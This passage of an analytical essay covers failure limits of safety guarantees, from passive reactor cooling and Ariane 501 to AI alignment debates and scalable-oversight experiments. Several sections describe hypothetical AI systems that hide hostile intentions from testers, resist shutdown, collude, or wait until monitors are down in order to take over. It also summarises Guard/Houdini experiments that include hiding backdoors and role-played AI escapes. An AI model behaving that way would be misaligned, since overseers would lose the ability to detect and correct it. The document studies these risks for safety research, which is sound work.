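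Only the difference in weight between warm and cool water drives such a loop. In a loop one metre tall, with one side at 60°C and the other at 40°C, the driving pressure is about 90 pascals, the pressure under 9 millimetres of water. A small pump can easily produce a hundred times as much. If a pocket of gas added 90 pascals of resistance, the natural flow would stop, while the pump would lose 1 percent of its pressure. In the model, s is large compared with C.

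In the late 1990s, Italian researchers developed REPAS, a method for estimating how often this happens. *The REPAS Study* starts from the view that a passive system should in theory be more reliable than an active one, but could still fail if the physics or starting conditions differ from what its designers expected. A European Union project later built REPAS into a broader method, RMPS (Reliability Methods for Passive Safety Functions).

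An RMPS analysis begins with one accident scenario and a definition of failure, such as the metal casing of the fuel exceeding a certain temperature. Analysts build a computer model of the plant and list the inputs they are unsure of, such as pressure, heat losses and friction in the pipes. They give each input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each, run the simulation, and repeat. The share of runs that end in failure is the estimated probability of failure. This works for distributions of any shape, so analysts do not need the formula for normally distributed variables.

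One run of the full simulation can take several hours, and estimating rare failures takes a great many runs. Analysts therefore often fit a simple formula to a limited number of full simulations and sample from the formula. An Argentine version of RMPS then runs the full model on the cases that the formula places close to failure, because errors in those cases change the result most.

Engineers disagree about what the resulting number describes. At an IAEA meeting in 2006, French proponents of RMPS argued that a passive cooling system has a reliability only in a given scenario. Indian researchers, who had developed a rival method called APSRA, thought that the system has an inherent reliability. APSRA traces each dangerous change in conditions to a failed component, such as a valve or a controller. The French objected that, because the physics is complex, a cooling loop may fail to reach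 a safe state even when it starts within its design conditions, and may reach one when it starts outside them. On that view, the edge of an operating regime doesn't sharply separate success from failure, and a reliability figure means very little without the conditions it applies to.

### Ninety-three simulations without a failure

*An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems* (Galushin, Trundle and colleagues, 2026) applies RMPS to the BWRX-300, a small reactor design. The reactor's isolation condenser is the same kind of safeguard that failed in Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. The BWRX-300's condenser has three loops, any one of which is enough to cool the reactor.

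They simulated a reactor shutdown 93 times with varied inputs. The peak temperature of the fuel casing averaged about 296°C, with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees. The limit was 1,204°C, some 18,000 standard deviations higher, and every statistical method they tried gave a failure probability of zero.

Galushin and colleagues replaced the zero with a probability of 1 in 10 million, partly because the rarest other failure in their plant model had about that probability.

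They had good reason to distrust the result. The temperatures varied by a twentieth of a degree, which suggests that none of the inputs varied in the study mattered much. The study also left out the way parallel loops affect one another and two known causes of loop failure, gas collecting in the pipes and unstable flow. Counting failures would have supported a much weaker claim than either figure. If the loop failed in 3 percent of cases, 93 runs would still have a 6 percent chance of producing no failures. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10 million by counting would take about 30 million runs.

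In their model of the whole plant, making the assigned number a hundred times larger raised the calculated rate of core damage by only 0.6 percent. But they assumed that circulation fails independently in each loop. They put the chance that the whole condenser system is unavailable at about 2.5 in 10 million. If some shared condition had a 1 in 100,000 chance of stalling all three loops, that alone would be about 40 times their estimate.

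More than four fifths of the calculated unavailability comes from false signals that close the isolation valves, often while another loop is down for maintenance. The condenser at Fukushima similarly depended on its valves and their control signals.

Better computers will not remove all of these limits. The IAEA's contributors concluded that data on such systems are scarce and that analysts often have to choose distributions by expert judgement. Some doubted that an operating pressure has a probability distribution at all, because it depends on how the plant's controllers behave, unlike the small random differences between mass-produced parts.

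The same doubt applies more strongly to AI safeguards under attack, where the load would be the attacker's skill and effort and the capacity would be the filter's resistance. An adaptive attacker does not choose attacks at random, so a guarantee that covers the worst input is more useful than an average over inputs.

### Certificates for image classifiers

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Researchers proposed many defences, and others broke many of them with stronger attacks. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated range can work, including attacks nobody has thought of.

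Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact size of that range for a method called randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, has an ordinary classifier label all the copies, and returns the most common label. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the top label, and q an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

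R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ is 0.5, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(q) is −2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest. Changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 has size 1, and so does changing a thousand pixel values by about 0.03 each.

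In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most of the votes cannot change. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary between the two labels, perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. For this classifier, with the numbers above, the top label's share of the vote falls from 99 percent to 91 percent at d = 0.5, 63 percent at d = 1 and 50 percent at d = 1.16, which is R.

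The share of wrong votes in this worst case is Φ(−(R − d)/σ). This is the load and capacity formula again, with R as the capacity, the attacker's distance d as the load and σ as the spread. The wrong label gains votes gradually as d grows, but the answer changes abruptly when that label gets a majority.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. The table gives the best result they found for each radius.

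| Radius | Share of images labelled correctly and certified to that radius | The same classifier's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise widens the range but makes the images harder to recognise, so the classifier performs worse within that range. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

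The guarantee ends at R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same p and q would give a different answer. The actual classifier may still give the same answer beyond R, but p and q are not enough to determine whether it does.

Even inside R, the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius. Near the edge of the range, the votes may be so evenly split that the classifier gives no answer. That may be enough for an attacker if the surrounding software lets unclassified images through.

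*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the range certified by ordinary smoothing is a ball around the image, with the same radius in every direction, and that researchers have worked on other shapes. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels barely changes what a person sees, but it changes so many pixel values that the new image may lie far outside the ball.

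### Distance between texts

Safeguards on language models need a measure of distance between texts, which is harder to define than distance between images because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened by 1 percent. Counting changed words tracks meaning badly. "Take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" differ by one word, while two polite refusals may have no words in common.

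Language models turn text into lists of numbers, and distances between those lists follow meaning more closely. But models learn this measure from data, and the measure can be wrong for unusual text. A certificate based on it would guarantee that the answer stays the same for texts that are close by this measure, which may not be the texts a person would consider similar.

Researchers can certify a safeguard against changes they can count. For example, one kind of certificate for text guarantees the same answer if an attacker changes, adds or deletes no more than a set number of words or characters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are nearly half a trillion ways to replace exactly two words of a 20-word request, but a certificate that covers all of them would still not cover an ordinary paraphrase.

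Another kind is statistical and bounds how often a model answers acceptably on prompts drawn at random from a defined set. This can help predict how the model will behave in ordinary use, but not under attack. Neither kind covers every wording of a harmful request, because nobody has formally defined which wordings those are.

### Guarantees that begin with "if"

The classifier's certificate has the form "if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies G", where A is the condition that the change is smaller than R, and G is the guarantee that the answer stays the same. Engineers make many guarantees in this form, about bridges as well as software.

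In logic, the statement "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds" counts as true whenever A is false. A proof of it therefore remains correct after conditions leave the operating regime, but it no longer shows whether the system is safe. People who remember G and forget A may not notice that the proof has stopped being evidence of safety.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows how this can happen. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and movements, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), found that software for aligning the sensors before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This had no purpose on Ariane 5, but on earlier Arianes it let engineers restart a countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used the feature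 once, in 1989.

One step converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin.

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 did, and after about 37 seconds a number that depended on that speed became too large for its storage format. The inertial reference unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had stopped a fraction of a second earlier. The failed unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as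 they would go, and the rocket broke up.

Three assumptions failed in succession, each failure making the next assumption false. The conversion was safe if horizontal velocity stayed in the expected range. Shutting the unit down was safe if the fault was a random hardware failure, which the backup would probably not share. The main computer steered correctly if the numbers it received were flight data.

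The assumption about velocity would have been easy to check. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board also saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

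The inquiry board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the operating restrictions that follow from how engineers built it. This would attach A to the device, so the next user would have to read it. In *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency (ESA), the board also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. That rule would have helped even if nobody had noticed the wrong assumption.

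Aircraft accidents show the same pattern. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a system meets its safety requirements. It attributes the accidents to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. If this is right, stronger proofs would mostly improve verification, which already works.

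### Proposals for provably safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this form for AI systems, built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In the terms above, the world model supplies A and the specification is G.

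Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss a serious flaw. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a deeper theory of structures eventually brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

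The proposal includes a simple calculation for cases where a world model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time". Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe in the model for n steps. The system is then safe in the real world for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 percent for a thousand steps but only 37 percent for a million. The true probability may be higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm.

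But the calculation requires knowing ε. An estimate from past use may not apply once a capable AI system is acting in the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

For self-driving cars, they suggest software that checks during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car then has a smaller guarantee instead of none. This works only if the software detects the change in time and the backup's assumptions are true.

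They also suggest a way to make A itself less demanding. The world model can list a set of possible behaviours for a person instead of predicting what that person will do, and the verifier must then prove the system safe for every behaviour in the set. A larger set covers more unexpected behaviour, but it makes the proof harder and may leave the system with few permitted actions.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the approach moves the problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on working out what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of formal rules, and that even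 with such rules we would lack accurate data on the starting conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby say the proposal covers only three of the eight steps they list for building critical systems. The omitted steps include searching for hazards and checking that the requirements cover them, two steps they consider among the most important and most likely to fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ariane 501 supports this. The engineers' reasoning about the unprotected variables was buried so deep in the project's documents that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it, and a plain statement of the limit could have saved the rocket. But people can write down only the assumptions they know they are making. At T2 Laboratories, nobody knew about the second reaction,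 so a formal model of the process would probably have left it out.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous system only needs to be right about the plan it follows to succeed, while a verifier's model has to be right about every plan the system might choose. Even if the AI system had an accurate model, people might not be able to read or check it.

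The proposal is most convincing for narrow devices. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Such devices need only a short specification and a world model that covers little beyond the machine. Even so, they note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs covered only by assumption. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice and what happens to them afterwards.

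## Arguments about whether safeguards carry over to more capable AI

Nobody can yet test a safeguard on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some researchers expect safeguards that work on today's models to fail on such a system, however thoroughly developers have tested them. Others expect developers to find and fix the failures as models approach that level.

### Before and after

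Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, made the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Safeguards have to work in the second period, but developers can test them only in the first.

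A supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town would be a weak test of whether he would abuse power over a country with an army, because the townspeople would be watching and could still remove him. A reader quoted the supplement in the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

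An AI might behave well in tests because it has no realistic chance of taking control. Researchers could simulate such a chance, or try to predict from the model's internal workings what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody can check in the conditions that matter until the AI really can take over. Space probe engineers have a similar problem, because they can't fully reproduce space on the ground. Some probes work the first time anyway, but their designers understand spacecraft far better than anyone understands AI.

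*The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, argues that many of the relevant problems do not arise naturally in weaker systems. Developers usually get AI to work by failing repeatedly and fixing what went wrong, and they can't do that if one of the failures kills everyone.

### Two dozen changes

In the discussion of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between the period when people survive failures and the period when they do not. Twelve of the changes appear earlier in milder form, and attentive developers notice them. Developers imagine six more and produce them on purpose to test their solutions. The last six surprise everyone. Two thirds of the tested solutions survive those six changes, but one third fail, and in the hypothetical those failures are enough to kill everyone.

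As an illustration, suppose humanity needs 18 solutions, one for each change that developers foresaw, and each has an independent two-in-three chance of surviving the surprises. The chance that all 18 survive is (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.07 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all 18 survive, each would need a 99.4 percent chance of surviving.

The argument has two main premises. The first is that many of the conditions safeguards depend on will change at about the same time, so developers cannot deal with the changes one by one. The second is that nobody will survive the first serious failure after these changes.

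Yudkowsky also assumes that every solution is necessary. If any one of the 18 were enough on its own, they would all fail only about once in 390 million cases. One participant in the discussion objected that if several monitors watch an AI and any of them can trigger a shutdown, a hostile AI has to get past them all. That is true of monitors that look for the same danger. But a fix for one problem usually does nothing about another, so a developer with 18 different problems can't count on one working solution to be enough.

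### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) gave a reason to expect many changes at once. Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, will not extend nearly as far. Soares calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

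Soares imagines a company that has trained its models to let operators shut them down, to avoid side effects and to answer moral questions correctly. The training seems to be working until one model makes a "sharp left turn", a rapid gain in general capability. What the model learned about facing unwelcome facts carries over to new situations, but its acceptance of shutdown does not.

The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led people to leave more descendants, including a taste for food and sex. It also produced intelligence that later proved good enough for a moon landing, although it had never selected people for their skill at building rockets. But when people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

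Soares's explanation is that an AI learns the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, so its abilities reinforce one another. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers want, because accurate thinking helps with almost any goal. An AI with a different goal also has a reason to get around its restrictions, since it can't achieve that goal if someone shuts it down.

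Evolution is only one example, and natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that developers have a better chance because they can anticipate the problem and adjust their training. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will act on its own rather than under supervision, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

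The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because a model can learn the answers without adopting the values. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet specify those levels. He acknowledges that people who are sceptical now are therefore likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. The prediction could still be true, but good results from current models will not settle the matter.

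### Growth in steps

OpenAI denies that many changes arrive together. It once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to come in a single leap, and it initially withheld the early language model GPT-2 partly for that reason. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, studies what goes wrong in real use, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes it very hard to plan without experience.

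Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, expects AI failures to get larger as AI gets more capable, so people would see many harmful accidents before one that could kill everyone. There would be no warning only if AI systems hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak doesn't think success will come by default. People may explain the accidents away and fail, but they would have had many chances to succeed.

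A record of good behaviour is stronger evidence that an AI is safe the more often a hostile AI would give itself away in tests. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a model would seize power if it could, and that such a model would give itself away in 1 percent of tests. After 300 tests without an incident, our estimate falls to about 0.5 percent. If such a model would never give itself away, the estimate stays at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

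Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied to Barak with a scenario in which the slips stop too early. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above some level of ability X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study hostile systems only below X, but their methods would have to work at Y. Just below X, researchers would miss many of the hostile systems. If a remedy seemed to work, they could not easily tell whether it had removed the bad intentions or just made the model better at hiding them. Greenblatt considers this scenario relatively pessimistic but not implausible.

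Yudkowsky replies, in the discussion under Barak's post, that even with gradual growth, developers still have to cross the gap between conditions where they can learn from failures and conditions where a failure kills them. He is right that gradual growth does not guarantee gradual failure, as the flood wall shows. But it does make it less likely that two dozen safeguards will reach their limits in the same month, and developers can learn something about the rest from those that fail early.

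The pace of AI progress also matters. Barak cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the length of the tasks AI could complete roughly quadrupled every year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Developers could retrain a classifier many times in that period, but they might not manage to invent and test a new training method.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts more of the pessimistic case than OpenAI does. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of moving from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano denies that conditions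 change so completely that earlier experience is useless.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, made a related objection to Yudkowsky. He argued that when developers test a safeguard in one situation and need it in another, anyone who expects it to fail has to explain what about the new situation would break it. One commenter on Barak's post gave the example of a machine built in America, which usually still works in Australia.

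Shlegeris worries that AI systems may be hostile to their developers, in which case a problem would become visible only when the systems were ready to act. Building systems able to take over would be much less dangerous if developers could be confident that the systems were not hostile when they gained that ability. Shlegeris wants developers to gain this confidence rather than go ahead and hope. They would have to learn a good deal about a model's aims while it is still weak, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they cannot reliably do.

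Other critics doubt OpenAI's plan for more practical reasons. MIRI complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the company had not made clear what "continuous" means, and that its plan relied on assumptions it had not proved. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement tilts it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, this would undermine the policy, because learning from failures protects people only if developers are willing to hold a model back.

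OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience showed that repair is possible while failures are small, but also that tests before deployment can miss new kinds of failure.

### Safety outside the model

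Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a model is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it, so the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. If they are right, a model's own safeguards can fail without disaster, because other defences remain. Applied to the pessimistic case, their argument contradicts the premise that nobody survives the first failure.

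One example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look the same as ordinary business mail, and the model that writes it never sees the harmful page or file. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are about ordinary biology.

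Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences at the points where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for instance, work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They would still have experts attack models before release, but mainly to get early warning of what attackers could do with them. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

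Traditional safety engineering also ties safety to the conditions of use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas safety work on the most advanced AI models is typically not limited to a specific use. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful.

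This reply applies only partly to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about people who misuse AI, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They do not discuss an AI that pursues its own aims.

Defences outside the model also have operating regimes. An email scanner that handles thousands of clumsy frauds may not handle millions of well-written ones, each tailored to its reader. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences place a large burden on everyone else, who must learn, for example, that a realistic video may be fake. Society takes time to adapt, so outside defences help most if AI improves slowly enough for people to build them. This reply therefore partly relies on OpenAI's assumption of gradual growth.

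### Stacking safeguards

Developers who cannot be sure that any one safeguard will carry over to more capable AI can use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses a simple calculation to show that the benefit depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. In the example, each of ten layers of protection fails one time in ten, and harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases (0.1¹⁰). If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the layers add no protection.

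Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is one shared edge, a condition past which every layer fails, and the chance of crossing it is c. Short of that edge, n layers fail independently, each with probability p. The chance that they all fail is then

P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

With p at 10 percent and c at 1 percent, the results are as follows.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, no shared edge | Chance that all fail, with the shared edge |
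|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% |

The second layer reduces the risk a great deal and the third reduces it somewhat, but with more layers it stays close to 1 percent. The developer can reduce it much further only by making it less likely that the shared edge is crossed or by adding a layer that still works beyond that edge. With ten layers, someone who overlooked the edge would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100 million.

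A less reliable safeguard can be the better choice if it fails independently of the others. Suppose a developer already has one layer that fails 1 percent of the time. A second layer that also fails 1 percent of the time, but always together with the first, adds nothing. One that fails 20 percent of the time, but independently, reduces the risk to 0.2 percent. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often give priority to less reliable but independent techniques. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change.

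Even independent layers protect less against an opponent who can wait than against accidents. Suppose each of three layers is down a tenth of the time, independently of the others. An accident at a random moment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past all three. An AI that could tell when the layers were down could wait until all three were down at once, and over a thousand separate moments it would have about a 63 percent chance of finding such a moment.

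### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, to find out how much the techniques have in common. One condition is extreme or sudden growth in capability, and the table shows their verdicts on it.

| Technique | How it works | Does it fail? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and the model learns from the ratings | Yes | People can't judge work far beyond their own ability |
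| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | Yes | After a sudden jump, the rater may be much weaker than the model |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | After a sudden jump, the supervisor may be too weak |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | Yes | At some level, people could no longer follow the debate |
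| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | No | It acts on whatever internal activity drives the behaviour |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the results | No | The person largely controls which skills the AI learns |
| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Unclear | Goals might emerge anyway, and even a chatbot could manipulate people |

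By that count, four techniques fail, two do not and one is unclear. In their text, however, Dung and Mai also count Scientist AI as failing, which would bring the failures to five out of seven.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail if capability jumps, so OpenAI's gradual path to more capable AI would help them. RLHF and debate fail once the AI is sufficiently more capable than its human judges, however slowly it gets there. Gradual growth would not prevent that failure, but it would give developers time to replace those two techniques.

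Iterated amplification passes largely because it limits how capable the AI can become. Requiring a person to break down every task probably caps the system's capability and is expensive, so developers under competitive pressure have a strong reason not to use it. Dung and Mai treat this disadvantage as a separate failure condition, and they mark both iterated amplification and Scientist AI as failing on it.

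The other failure conditions include models that pretend to be aligned and AI systems that collude with one another. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit today's training methods, but they share nearly all of their failure conditions, so a developer who combined them would gain much less than a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In the table, both fail only when alignment training generalises dangerously. That condition is close to what Soares fears, and every technique except Scientist AI fails under it. But nobody had yet shown that debate works as a training method for a highly capable general-purpose model.

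Two researchers made all of these judgements from the literature and their own reasoning. They ran no experiments, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A mark for failure means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so we can't take values for p or c from the table. Some of the marks are also debatable. For example, iterated amplification is marked as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

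Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and the wider social setting, though they consider these promising parts of a defence in depth. A developer who combined training techniques with such measures might well face fewer conditions under which all the safeguards fail together. But outside measures can fail together too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. For instance, if a bank, its regulator and its security contractor all used the same model to look for fraud, they would probably miss the same cases.

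## Experiments that vary the capability of the model

Dung and Mai judged from the literature which techniques would fail on more capable AI. Researchers have also tested this on a small scale by keeping a safeguard fixed and changing the model. The safeguards they tested include supervision by weaker models, safety tests before release, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A few safeguards worked better on more capable models.

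### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

People can't judge work far beyond their own ability, so one set of proposals, called scalable oversight, would have weaker but trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the supervision.

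| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success against a Houdini 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

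The points come from the Elo system for rating chess players. If the Guard's rating at a game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard with the same rating as its Houdini opponent wins half its games, one rated 200 points lower wins 24 percent, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If two models' ratings there differ by 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

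They then fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more because the stronger ones more often produced a program that worked, but they were no better at hiding a fault from the Guard.

The success rates in the table are calculated from these lines and assume the best number of steps in a chain of supervision. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. Suppose that each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and that a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points more capable. If a model halfway between them serves as a second supervisor, each supervisor is 200 points ahead of its opponent at the game and wins 76 percent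 of the time. Both win 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single supervisor. With ten steps, each supervisor wins 89 percent of the time, but all ten win only 31 percent of the time.

A judge who guessed at random would win half the debates, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win, so rates near 10 percent reflect some skill, but far too little to rely on. Success generally fell further as the gap widened, though in Debate it levelled off at about 50 percent.

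This decline is gradual, but Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines and a smooth formula, which could hardly have shown anything else. Their results therefore can't be used to test whether capability might jump suddenly, as Soares predicts.

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by training it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level model learned a task only from the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The student outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the difference in capability between them.

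### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Later experiments on debate show a more complicated pattern than a single line. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical subjects. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the subject. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

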